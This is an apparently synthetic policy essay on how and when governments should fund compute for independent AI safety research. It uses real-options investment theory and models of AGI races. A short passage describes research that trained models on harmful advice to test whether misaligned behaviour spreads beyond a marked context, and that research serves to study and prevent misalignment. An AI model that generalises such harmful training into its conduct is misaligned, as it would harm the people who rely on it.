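# When Governments Should Commit Public Computing Power to AI Safety Research

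## What a government commits when it funds compute for safety research

Compute is the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. In discussions of AI, the word mostly refers to specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), though *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) also includes the services and infrastructure around them. Providers usually allocate compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

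Public compute is compute that a government pays for and gives to chosen users, whether it owns the machines or rents them. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, likewise defines it by public money, without specifying who owns the machines. Several governments now run such programmes, mainly for academic scientists. Some users do independent safety work, meaning safety research and model testing by people whom the model's developer neither employs nor directs.

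A government that wants to support safety research can commit money to compute now, in steps, or later, when it knows more. A commitment here means spending or a contract whose cost the government cannot fully recover if it changes its mind.

### What independent safety work does with compute

Much of the work consists of running existing models many times. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, and its result depends on how much compute the tester can use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When AISI raised the token budget on narrower hacking tasks from 2.5 million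 to 50 million, the length of task that the leading models could finish 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. A tester with the smaller budget would have greatly underestimated these models. On a healthcare test, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

Repeating tests multiplies their cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine tests once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, estimates that running everything eight times, enough for credible statistics, would cost roughly $320,000.

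Other researchers train models, which can be cheap when the models are small. The training runs for *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) took about 120 GPU-hours. They would cost about $300 at $2.50 an hour, the price that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* assumes for Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip.

Results at one model size do not always carry over to another. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to teach models that unsafe behaviour belongs only in one marked context. The researchers then trained the models on harmful advice and checked whether the harm spread outside that context. The method worked on a model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it did not work consistently at 30 billion and gave mixed results at 550 billion.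 The team had tuned its settings only for the middle size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. Still, a researcher limited to the smallest model would have dismissed the method. The project also shows that research can be partly independent of AI companies. Its lead author works at Geodesic Research, but one co-author works at OpenAI and the models came from Nvidia.

Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, needs access that companies rarely sell. *eDIF* (2025) explains that commercial interfaces return a model's answers without the calculations behind them. Researchers therefore use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but running large ones takes more hardware than many universities have.

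Compute alone helps less with testing models before release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testers describe having days instead of weeks with a new model, often through a single connection with usage caps that they share with other testers. Companies grant this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, attributes the short windows, the capped access and even the expense of the tests to that. A government machine can cover part of the cost, but the company still decides whether anyone may run its model there. Companies have sometimes agreed. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, told US congressional leaders that Los Alamos National Laboratory had run OpenAI's o3 on its own Venado supercomputer. That was for national security research, though, not for an outside test of the model.

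### Why users outside the companies may want a public supply

Safety researchers at an AI company compete with everyone else there for chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among paying customers, safety research and capability research, the work of making models more powerful. In the model, safety research starts with 5 percent. Any increase has to come from the compute used for customers, who bring in revenue, or for capability research, which keeps the company level with its rivals.

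When researchers outside the AI companies publish a finding, anyone can use it, including the companies, so the researchers earn too little from it to pay market prices for chips. Nagar and Eaves make this argument about university science in general, and it applies to safety research with little change. The effect is already visible in testing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) links the rising cost of running benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, to the growth of private testing firms with the capital to pay for them. Evidence submitted to the UK's *Future of compute review* recommended that the government explore more capacity for academics, with safety researchers among the priorities.

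A researcher who relies on an AI company's computing credits also has a reason not to offend the company. The AI researcher Stella Biderman told Marketplace (2025), an American business news programme, that she believes in research that needs no help or funding from powerful technology companies. Her organisation runs on grants and donated cloud services.

The size of the need is open to dispute. In a survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, academics reported spending less on compute than industry researchers but using similar amounts of hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, although their share may since have grown. A government that needs compute quickly could therefore look for capacity to rent.

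### The forms a commitment can take

A government can supply compute in at least six ways, which differ in how much the government can recover if plans change and how soon researchers can start. The entries below are based on the nature of each arrangement, and actual terms vary by contract.

| Form | What the government can recover | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| Owned supercomputer | The resale value of the chips, which falls with age; little of the spending on building, cooling and installation | Often years; less where a building with power already exists |
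| Multi-year cloud contract | Whatever the exit terms allow | Weeks to months, if the provider has spare chips |
| Vouchers for commercial cloud services | All the money that users have not yet spent | Months to set up the scheme, then days or weeks for each user |
| Reserved share of an existing machine | Nearly everything, since the hours go back to other users | Weeks to months |
| Site with power but no chips | Much of its value, if another tenant wants it | Often years for the site, then months for the chips |
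| Donated capacity | Little, because the government has spent little | Weeks to months, on the donor's terms |

Buying a supercomputer ties up the most money for the longest time. Davies and Vipra say that traditional procurement cycles for public supercomputers often last more than five years. One British machine, which the government had paused when they wrote, was estimated to cost about £900 million. In return, the state decides who uses the computer, and no cloud provider can raise the price or end the service. But the state also risks choosing the wrong design. ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer, uses only general-purpose processors, which are poorly suited to AI research, and some people now regard that choice as the "wrong bet".

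*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) names speed as the main benefit of contracting with private firms, since the state avoids years of building, and dependence on a few dominant suppliers as a serious drawback. A cloud contract can also be harder to leave than it looks. A government that commits to paying for a thousand GPUs for four years but needs them for only one still owes the other three years' fees, unless it negotiated the right to leave early. Providers normally want a higher hourly price for that right.

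Vouchers let researchers choose their own supplier. Davies and Vipra point out that the state then avoids detailed decisions about hardware and leaves some of the risk with private firms and researchers. But a voucher doesn't secure any capacity, so if rental prices double, it buys half as many hours.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US service that lets researchers examine the internals of large open models remotely, draws its computing capacity from an existing public centre at the University of Illinois. The US National Science Foundation supported the service with a $9 million award, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Arrangements like this start quickly and are easy to undo. Their main drawback, which no budget records, is that they displace work other scientists would have done with the same computing hours.

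Some programmes in Davies and Vipra's study supply only land, power and other supporting elements. A powered site can't produce research until chips arrive, but it shortens the lead time between a decision to build and the first useful computation. It also lets the government choose the chips later, which is useful because they become outdated faster than any other part of a data centre.

Relying on donations requires the least public money. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million from private partners. This is a problem for safety research because Sitaraman and Parek list OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors, companies whose models an independent tester would most want to examine.

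### Worth the cost, and worth the cost now

Governments commonly judge a project by its net present value, which is its benefits minus its costs, both converted to today's value. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* tells British officials to multiply each year's costs and benefits by a discount factor, which gives later years less weight. In February 2026 the factor was based on a rate of 3.5 percent a year above inflation. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) also counts non-financial benefits, including security and health.

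Suppose a cluster of GPUs costs £100 million today and yields safety research worth £40 million at the end of each of the next three years. Discounted at 3.5 percent a year, those three benefits are worth about £112 million today. The net present value is about £12 million, so the cluster is worth its cost.

Now suppose the government could wait a year and buy an equivalent cluster for £80 million. If the research were still worth £40 million in each of the three years after purchase, the net present value, discounted to today, would rise to about £31 million. Waiting would then be the better choice, even though buying now would also have a positive net present value.

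The answer reverses if the research has a deadline. If it is useful only until the end of the third year, because developers and regulators will by then have made the decisions it could inform, a government that waits gets two years of benefit instead of three. In present value, that benefit is worth about £73 million and the purchase costs about £77 million, so the government loses roughly £4 million. Buying at once would still gain it £12 million.

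Asking whether a project is worth the cost compares it with doing nothing, while asking whether it is worth the cost now compares it with the same project at a later date, or in a smaller or more flexible version. Under ATAP, the Australian guidance on appraising transport projects, an official should check that the expected gain from being able to adapt exceeds the extra cost or the benefit forgone. For safety research, the £40 million is the hardest number to estimate because the benefit it represents has no market price and much of it comes from preventing accidents that may never happen.

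### What waiting gains and loses

When a government should commit compute depends on what it would learn and what benefit it would lose by waiting, and on the risk of stranded capacity. Stranded capacity is equipment, buildings or power supply that the government has already paid for but whose benefits no longer justify the cost.

By waiting a year, a government can learn which chips suit safety work, where prices are heading and which research methods deserve a larger trial. Officials who plan AI machines know little of this. Davies and Vipra found that they lack reliable forecasts of demand, so they decide how much to spend by judgement. But a government that would buy the same cluster whatever it learned gains nothing by waiting, except any fall in price. Some information, such as how many safety researchers will use a machine, comes only from providing one.

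The benefit lost to delay depends on how fast models change. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that pace held, a testing programme that started a year late would have to test models that could complete tasks almost six times as long. Lehane says that models improve within months, while new compute takes much longer to install. OpenAI has an interest in governments buying compute to run its models, but any buyer would face this mismatch. Research also builds on earlier research. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates and lowers every later risk, so a year's delay loses more than that year's findings.

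Capacity can end up stranded because newer chips make the old ones too expensive to run, because researchers move to methods that need different hardware, or because companies refuse access to the models that researchers were meant to test on it. Companies run the same risk. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic warns that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. A company can try to use spare chips to sell more services, and a government can offer them to other scientists. If medical or climate researchers use the hours, the loss is only the difference in value between their work and the safety research that did not happen. A government can share a general-purpose GPU cluster this way, but it can hardly do so with a high-security machine built to hold one company's unreleased models.

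## What investment theory says about waiting

In the cluster example, the government knew how much it would save by waiting. Waiting can also be worthwhile when nobody expects costs to fall, because the investor may learn something useful in the meantime. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates this with an imaginary factory. It costs $800, opens at once and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The investor discounts future money at 10 percent a year.

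The expected price in every later year is $100, so a factory that opens today is worth $1,100 and has a net present value of $300. An investor who waits a year will build only if the price has risen, and that plan has a net present value of $386. Waiting is therefore better by $86, even though building now would be profitable.

The $86 combines a loss and a gain. Delay by itself costs about $27, because the investor gives up $100 of revenue this year and saves only $73 by paying for the factory later. But half the time, waiting saves the investor from spending $800 on a factory worth $550. Avoiding that $250 loss is worth about $114 today, after discounting and allowing for the even odds.

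Waiting has this value only if the investor can still build later and cannot get the money back. An investor who had to choose between now and never should build now. A resale market would reduce the value of waiting, but in this example building now would be the better choice only if the investor could recover more than $740 of the $800 after bad news. A government probably couldn't recover that much from a year-old supercomputer, though it might from a reserved share of an existing machine. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, study the extreme case, in which an investor can undo everything at no cost. The investor should then invest whenever the project currently earns enough to cover the cost of the money tied up in it and pull out when it doesn't, so uncertainty about the future doesn't affect the timing.

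### From wilderness to stock options

The theory began with public decisions about land. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry both considered developments that nobody can undo, such as paving over a wilderness. If people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, developing it now destroys the chance to act on that knowledge. An appraisal that compares only the expected costs and benefits of building omits this loss.

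Economists call the missing item quasi-option value. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the factory example it is $114. Subtracting the $27 that delay costs leaves $86, which is the option value of waiting, or the overall gain from deciding later with better information instead of committing now. The two values are easy to confuse. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the 1974 concept of quasi-option value relates to the approach in Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, the best-known account of the theory.

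That later approach borrows from finance. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982; journal version 1986) begins with a government considering whether to build a canal through Everglades National Park. It treats the government as if it held a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder can wait to see how the share price moves, but loses that freedom by buying. Economists now use the term "real option" for the right, but not the obligation, to make, delay, enlarge or abandon an investment.

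### The ratio of benefit to cost that justifies committing

In the factory example, all the news arrives at once. In McDonald and Siegel's model, it arrives continuously. V is the present value of all the benefits a project would bring if it started at that moment. It follows a steady trend with random percentage changes around it, a process that economists also use to describe share prices. The cost, I, is fixed, and the investor cannot recover it. The best policy is to wait until V reaches a threshold, V*, and then commit.

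To find the threshold, suppose that the investor plans to commit when V reaches some level C. The payoff will be C − I, but it will come at an unknown date, so the investor has to discount it. McDonald and Siegel show that the average discount factor is (V/C) to the power b, where b is a number greater than 1. A higher C brings a larger payoff and a longer wait. The product of the payoff and the discount factor is largest at

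V* = [b / (b − 1)] · I

where

b = 1/2 − (r − d)/s² + √( [(r − d)/s² − 1/2]² + 2r/s² )

Here r is the riskless interest rate, and the volatility, s, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V. The cost of delay, d, is the yearly benefit, as a share of V, that the investor misses by holding the option instead of the project. Formally, d is the return that investors require minus the rate at which they expect V to grow. It also includes any benefits lost to rivals while the investor waits.

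If the interest rate and the cost of delay are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, the terms with r − d disappear, b is 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, and the threshold is twice the project's cost. An investor should therefore wait even if a project's benefits are 1.9 times its cost. Pindyck calls volatilities of 20 or 30 percent conservative for many projects.

If the interest rate stays at 4 percent but the cost of delay and the volatility each rise to 40 percent, the value of starting the project falls by about 30 percent in the first year, on average. b is then about 5.6, and the threshold is about 1.2 times the cost. The high cost of delay removes most of the reason to wait, even though the future is twice as uncertain.

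The table gives the threshold, as a multiple of the cost, for a wider range of values. The interest rate is 4 percent throughout.

| Cost of delay per year | Threshold at 20% volatility | Threshold at 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.00 | 3.73 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 1.46 |
| 40% | 1.06 | 1.22 |

As the cost of delay grows without limit, the threshold falls toward 1, which is the ordinary rule that benefits should exceed costs. At realistic values, the threshold usually stays above 1. McDonald and Siegel find that even when V is likely to fall by 25 percent in the coming year, it can be right to wait until benefits exceed costs by as much as 20 percent.

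Research can also lose its value suddenly, for instance if a developer releases a model before outside testers have finished with it. McDonald and Siegel allow for a constant risk that V drops to zero, which affects the threshold in the same way as a higher discount rate. With an interest rate of 4 percent, a volatility of 20 percent and no other trend in V, a 20 percent yearly risk of such a drop lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.33. If the drop would also hit a project that is already running, however, the risk lowers V from the start as well as the threshold.

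### When costs and benefits both fall

The formula above holds the cost fixed, but the cost of a given amount of computing usually falls. A simpler calculation, which leaves out uncertainty, shows how to weigh falling costs against deadlines. Let the cost of the hardware fall at a rate g per year and the value of the work fall at a rate h per year.

Suppose that the government postpones the project for a short time. Per year of delay, it gains (r + g) · I, which is the interest on money it has not yet spent plus the fall in the price. It loses (r + h) · V, because the benefits come later and are smaller when they come. It should commit once the loss is at least as large as the gain, which happens when

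V / I ≥ (r + g) / (r + h)

If the work loses value faster than the hardware gets cheaper, the fraction on the right is below 1, but the threshold never falls below 1 because the government shouldn't pay more for a project than it is worth. The ratio of benefit to cost then falls every year, so the government should start the project now or not at all. Waiting is worthwhile only if g is larger than h. McDonald and Siegel also treat the case where the cost changes, and their formula reduces to this one when neither cost nor benefit is uncertain.

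The cluster in the earlier example had benefits of £112 million and a cost of £100 million, a ratio of 1.12, at a discount rate of 3.5 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that hardware costs fall at 30 percent a year and the value of the work falls at 10 percent. The threshold is then about 2.5. The ratio takes roughly four years to reach it, and waiting that long raises the net present value from £12 million to about £39 million. If the work loses value at 25 percent a year, the threshold is 1.18 and the best date to buy is about a year away. Waiting until then gains less than £1 million, much less than the likely error in any estimate of the benefits. If the work loses value at 40 percent a year, the government should buy now.

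Uncertainty raises all these thresholds. Only the volatility of the ratio V/I matters, so swings that change benefits and costs by the same proportion cancel out. With a volatility of 40 percent, the threshold rises from 2.5 to about 3.3 when the work loses value at 10 percent a year, and from 1 to about 1.4 when it loses value at 40 percent a year. A government that expects to learn something by waiting should therefore require benefits to exceed costs by some margin, even if its research will soon be out of date.

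### The bad news principle

Not all news is worth waiting for. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, gave a rule for when to wait in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980). An investor should commit if delay costs more than the probability that news will soon reveal the commitment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. In the factory example, delay costs $27 and that product is $114, so the investor should wait.

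This rule does not depend on good news. If the widget price might rise to $300 instead of $150, the factory becomes far more valuable, but the gain from waiting stays at $86, because an investor who waits can still build after the price rises. If the price might fall to $25 instead of $50, the gain grows to $211. Economists call this the bad news principle.

Under the principle, a government deciding whether to buy compute now or wait a year need only consider what it might learn in that year that would make it regret buying, such as a collapse in chip prices or anything else that would leave the capacity stranded. The chance that safety research proves more valuable than officials expected is not a reason to wait, as long as the government could still expand quickly.

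Bernanke also points out that uncertainty does not affect the decision whether to wait unless it will shrink soon. A government may be deeply unsure whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, but if it expects to be just as unsure in a year, that doubt gives it no reason to wait the year. Waiting for information is most useful to an investor with little experience. Bernanke compares such an investor's beliefs to a nearly empty urn of black and white marbles, to which each observation adds one marble and so changes the mix a great deal.

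Bernanke applies the same reasoning to how much to buy. An investor should add capacity until the expected regret over the last unit equals the cost of delaying it. A government that is almost certain to need 500 GPUs, but unsure whether it will need 5,000, could buy 500 now and decide on the rest later. The prospect of learning generally favours smaller irreversible commitments. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

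### Long lead times

The bad news principle assumes that an investor who hears good news can build at once, which is often false for large machines. Economists disagree about what happens when construction takes years.

Pindyck describes a model he developed with Saman Majd in 1987, in which a firm can spend only so much per year on construction but can pause at no cost. Slower construction raises the threshold for investing, because the firm knows less about what the project will be worth on completion and earns nothing in the meantime. A very high cost of delay always favours an early start in the simpler model, but here it can raise the threshold, because the project also loses value during construction.

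Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange found in 1996 that greater uncertainty can bring investment forward when lead times are long. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) reached a similar result for a firm like an electric utility, which must meet unpredictable demand and pays a penalty for each unit it falls short. When a plant takes one year to build, more uncertainty leads the firm to build later. When it takes eight years, uncertainty hardly changes the timing, and for plausible values the firm builds slightly earlier and chooses a smaller plant. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) reworked the 1996 model and found that, with a long enough lag, moderate uncertainty encourages investment but greater uncertainty discourages it.

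An example shows how uncertainty can favour an early start. Suppose a machine takes two years to build and its research will be useful only until the end of the fourth year. The machine costs £20 million at the start and another £80 million a year later. For simplicity, the example ignores discounting. If the research will certainly be worth £60 million a year, starting now brings two years of research worth £120 million, a gain of £20 million. Starting a year later brings only one year of research, which is worth less than the machine costs, so a government that waited would never build.

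Now suppose the research will be worth either £120 million a year or nothing, with equal probability, and the government will find out which in a year. If it has started, it can finish the machine after good news and gain £140 million, or stop after bad news and lose £20 million, for an average gain of £60 million. If it has waited, it gains £20 million after good news and nothing after bad news, for an average of £10 million. The expected value of the research is the same as before, but the advantage of starting now has grown from £20 million to £50 million, because the government can stop after bad news but cannot recover the lost year after good news.

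This result depends on the first step being cheap. If the government had to pay the whole £100 million at the start, it would gain only £20 million on average by starting now, and the advantage over waiting would shrink to £10 million.

Which investment model fits public compute depends on what happens during a shortage. If safety researchers can do the same work later with little loss, the case resembles Majd and Pindyck's, and a long lead time adds to the reasons for caution. If a missed test of a new AI model has no value afterwards, the case is closer to the electric utility's. In practice, uncertainty has mostly led companies to invest less. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* finds this in data on US manufacturing firms. But a manufacturer can often let customers wait or turn them away, while a tester cannot postpone a model's release.

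### Learning by starting, and keeping a way out

Investors can learn some things about a project only by spending money on it. Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman modelled this in 1981 with projects in which each stage of spending reveals more about the value of the finished product. They assumed that this value does not change over time, so an investor who waits learns nothing. In such cases it can be right to begin a project even if it looks like a bad investment as a whole.

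Pindyck adapts the factory example to show why. Suppose the factory costs $1,200 and the investor can build it only this year. It is worth $1,100 on average, so building it would lose $100 on average. But for $50 the investor can first find out whether the widget price will rise. If it will, the factory is worth $1,600 and the investor builds it. If not, the investor doesn't build and loses only the $50. Doing the research before deciding is worth $150 on average, while committing to both the research and the factory at the start would lose $150 on average.

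Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stresses that the original argument for postponing land development concerned information that arrives whether or not anyone builds. A government can learn where chip prices are going just by waiting, but it has to build something to learn how much demand there is for a public machine. It can measure that demand with a small pilot while it waits on prices. Pindyck mentions a similar, earlier dispute in which oil companies argued that only demonstration plants could reveal the cost of synthetic fuels and that the government should help pay for them. The companies stood to gain from the money, but their argument could still be right. Officials can test the same argument for a computing pilot by asking which later decision its results would change.

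The same idea applies to a commitment made in stages that can stop after any stage. In Pindyck's example of an oil company, buying a reserve gives the company the right to drill, and drilling gives it the capacity to produce. To decide how much to pay for the reserve, the company first works out the oil price at which drilling would be worthwhile, then the value of the right to drill. A government could value a site with a power supply in the same way, and should pay no more for it than the value of the right to install chips there quickly.

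A government can also pay for flexibility in the equipment itself. Hua He and Pindyck studied a firm that makes two products with unpredictable demand and can buy either a specialised machine for each product or a more expensive machine that makes both. The flexible machine is worth its higher price if the firm is likely enough to need to switch production between products. The same reasoning can justify paying more for a GPU cluster that other scientists could take over.

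Being able to switch a project off only partly protects its owner against uncertainty. In another of Pindyck's models, a factory costs $100 to build and $10 for each unit it makes, and its owner can stop and restart production for free. Without uncertainty, the owner should build when the product sells for at least $14. The price has to reach $23.80 if volatility is 20 percent, and $34.90 if it is 40 percent. Stopping production saves the running costs but doesn't recover the $100. Most of a supercomputer's cost comes before its first calculation, so being able to abandon construction early is worth more than being able to turn off the finished machine.

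Delaying an exit can have option value too. If closing a project and reopening it both cost money, its owners may reasonably keep it going at a loss in case conditions improve. Pindyck uses this to explain why many copper mines that opened when prices were high stayed open in the mid-1980s, when inflation-adjusted copper prices were at their lowest since the Great Depression. A government that plans to stop after a disappointing first stage should expect to hear the same argument for continuing, and the argument may sometimes be correct.

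### When the benefit has no market price

The mathematics comes from finance and may not apply to public safety. The usual proof of the threshold formula requires a traded asset whose price moves exactly in step with the project's value. An oil company can use oil futures, but no asset tracks the value of preventing AI accidents, so there is no price history from which to measure that value's volatility.

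The formula can also be derived without the traded asset. Pindyck does this with dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from future decisions to find the best one today. The solution has the same form, but someone has to choose the discount rate, because no theory determines the correct one. HM Treasury sets the rate for British officials.

Volatility is a harder problem. Pindyck concedes that applying the method to wilderness would require modeling how society's valuation of it will change. The table of thresholds suggests that the problem matters less when the cost of delay is high. If that cost is 4 percent, doubling the volatility moves the threshold from 2.0 to 3.7, so an official who doesn't know the volatility can't say much about when to commit. If the cost is 40 percent, the same doubling moves the threshold only from 1.06 to 1.22. For a government that thinks safety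 research loses its value quickly, the cost of delay deserves far more study than the volatility.

HM Treasury's guidance recommends real options analysis for projects that are very uncertain or difficult to reverse, but warns that the probabilities this analysis needs can introduce "spurious accuracy". For decisions that are irrevocable or expensive to reverse, it also suggests decision trees, which are diagrams that set out each choice and each possible piece of news in order. A decision tree doesn't require an estimate of volatility. The factory example is a decision tree with one choice and one piece of news.

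Officials can also calculate a switching value, the value of an unknown quantity at which the decision would change. In the factory example, investing now is better than waiting if the probability of a price rise is above 88 percent, so the investor only needs to know whether the probability is above or below that figure. HM Treasury recommends the same approach for benefits that have no price, and it generally counts effects on national security among them. Officials work out how much such a benefit would have to be worth for the project to break even, and then explain whether past evidence makes that likely.

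The government would break even on the £100 million cluster, which runs for three years, if the research were worth about £36 million a year. If the threshold is 1.2 times the cost, the research would have to be worth about £43 million a year, and if the threshold is twice the cost, about £71 million. Officials can't measure the value of the research to the nearest million, but they may well be able to agree that it is above £71 million a year or below £36 million. The decision depends on the cost of delay and the volatility only if their estimates fall between those two figures.

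These thresholds compare a project with the same project at a later date, so they don't conflict with HM Treasury's rule against rejecting a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs is below a fixed number, such as two. One reason for that rule is that the ratio leaves out benefits without a price. An official can respect both the rule and the threshold by listing "start in a year, if conditions are right" as a separate option and appraising it next to "start now". HM Treasury also requires officials to correct for their habit of underestimating costs and delays and overestimating benefits. The later project needs that correction as much as the earlier one, because a postponed machine can also arrive late.

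## What models of AI races imply for public safety spending

The investors in the earlier examples could wait without losing the project to anyone else. Suppose instead that the widget market has room for only one factory, and that a rival may build it during the year whatever happens to the price. Without a rival, building at once was worth $300 and waiting was worth $386. If the rival has more than about a 22 percent chance of building first, waiting is worth less than $300 and the investor should build now. The future price is as uncertain as before, but the investor is less likely to still have the chance to build once the price is known.

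The problem gets harder when the rival is making the same calculation. In 1985 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed firms that can each be first to adopt a new technology. Tan (2026) recounts in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that each firm moves earlier to get ahead of the other, until leading is worth no more than following. If the second firm gets nothing, that point comes as soon as the benefits cover the cost. An investor without a rival, facing a 4 percent cost of delay and 20 percent volatility, would have waited until the benefits were twice the cost, so rivalry can eliminate the entire option value of waiting.

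Helen Weeds found in 2002 that rivals may all hold back when volatility and technical risk are high enough. Tan argues that this will not happen in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work humans do.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

In Tan's game, two players, for example two states, decide whether to deploy AGI. V is the value of AGI that works safely, I is the cost of deploying it, and π is the probability that it is safe. If it isn't safe, each player loses D. S is the share of the value that goes to the player who did not deploy. The expected payoffs are

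first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to be first once the upper payoff exceeds the lower one. Both contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out of the comparison. The threshold for deploying is

V = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

and the size of the catastrophe does not affect it. A player with no rival would deploy only if the expected payoff were positive, which requires

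V = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

In one example, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each player 100, AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. Competing players deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, while a player without a rival would wait until it was worth 37.5. If AGI is worth 25, deploying first has an expected payoff of −10 and being second has an expected payoff of −20, so both players rush to deploy even though each expects a loss. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Raising the cost of a catastrophe to 200 widens this region, because the upper threshold rises to 62.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5.

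The comparison between −10 and −20 assumes that the rival will deploy. If neither player deployed, both would get zero, and a player who trusted the other to hold back would hold back too. In a 2025 study at the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their analysis describes players who have not started racing, and that players already in a race assume their rival will accelerate. The two models therefore differ mainly in what each player believes about the other.

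In Tan's model, a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, may not make developers more careful, though many people expect it to. An accident that raises everyone's estimate of D, the damage from a catastrophe, changes nothing, because D cancels out. It can even speed up the race if each player thinks itself safer than its rival. Suppose a player puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent. Its threshold is 6.25 if D is 100 and zero if D is 200, because beating its less careful rival then seems urgent. An accident might also lower both players' estimates of π, the chance of deploying safely, but even at 50 percent the threshold is only 20, below the value of 25 at which both were ready to deploy. A government that plans to build up safety research after the first serious accident should not count on the race pausing while it does so.

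Tan proposes two ways to close the region. One is a penalty that falls only on the player who deploys, which stops the catastrophe from cancelling out. In the example, a penalty of 100 for an unsafe deployment raises the competitive threshold to 37.5, the value at which a player with neither a rival nor a penalty would deploy. A penalty of 200, twice the damage to one player, raises it to 62.5, the value at which deployment is worthwhile for both players together. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice a global catastrophe, but smaller penalties still raise the threshold. Because nobody could collect the money after an existential disaster, Tan would have developers deposit it beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. This requires certifiers who can test the most advanced models, so it creates a demand for independent evaluation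 that hardly exists today.

The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a treaty that distributes the winner's gains. In the example, the second player would have to receive 40 percent of the prize to reach the same threshold of 62.5. With an equal split, neither player has any reason to go first.

Better safety research also affects this region. If it raises π from 80 to 90 percent, the threshold for a player without a rival falls from 37.5 to 22.2, and deploying an AGI worth 25 then has a positive expected payoff. Tan takes the speed of safety learning as given, but a public research programme could change it more directly than any other part of the game.

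Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves it to later work to price the option of waiting, so the model's thresholds don't depend on volatility. They explain why players might not slow down, but because the model has no timeline, a government cannot use them to estimate how much time it has.

### Races in which companies choose their speed

Companies also decide every day how to divide scarce resources between speed and safety, a choice that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed and the danger rises. Like Tan, they find that firms can race towards something with a negative expected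 value, which happens in their model when the market is larger than a critical size.

They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. A government that gave AI companies compute for safety work would be adding to their resources, while compute for outside researchers would not do this directly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry into the race can improve welfare in some circumstances, but entering the race is quite different from funding tests of other people's models.

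Higher risk can slow a race if firms keep adjusting their speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities advance alongside a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both face a risk of disaster, which grows as that firm moves further past it. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but perpetual racing is impossible if it is high. This differs from Tan's result because a firm in this model can change both the danger and its rival's behaviour by slowing down, while Tan's players expect the rival to deploy anyway.

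Two further findings favour independent safety work. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety advances quickly, and harder when firms can hide what their internal models can do. Public research could speed up safety progress, and public evaluation could make capabilities harder to hide, provided that companies give evaluators access. Fudenberg and Koh treat safety progress as determined outside their model, so they do not calculate how much public money would speed it up.

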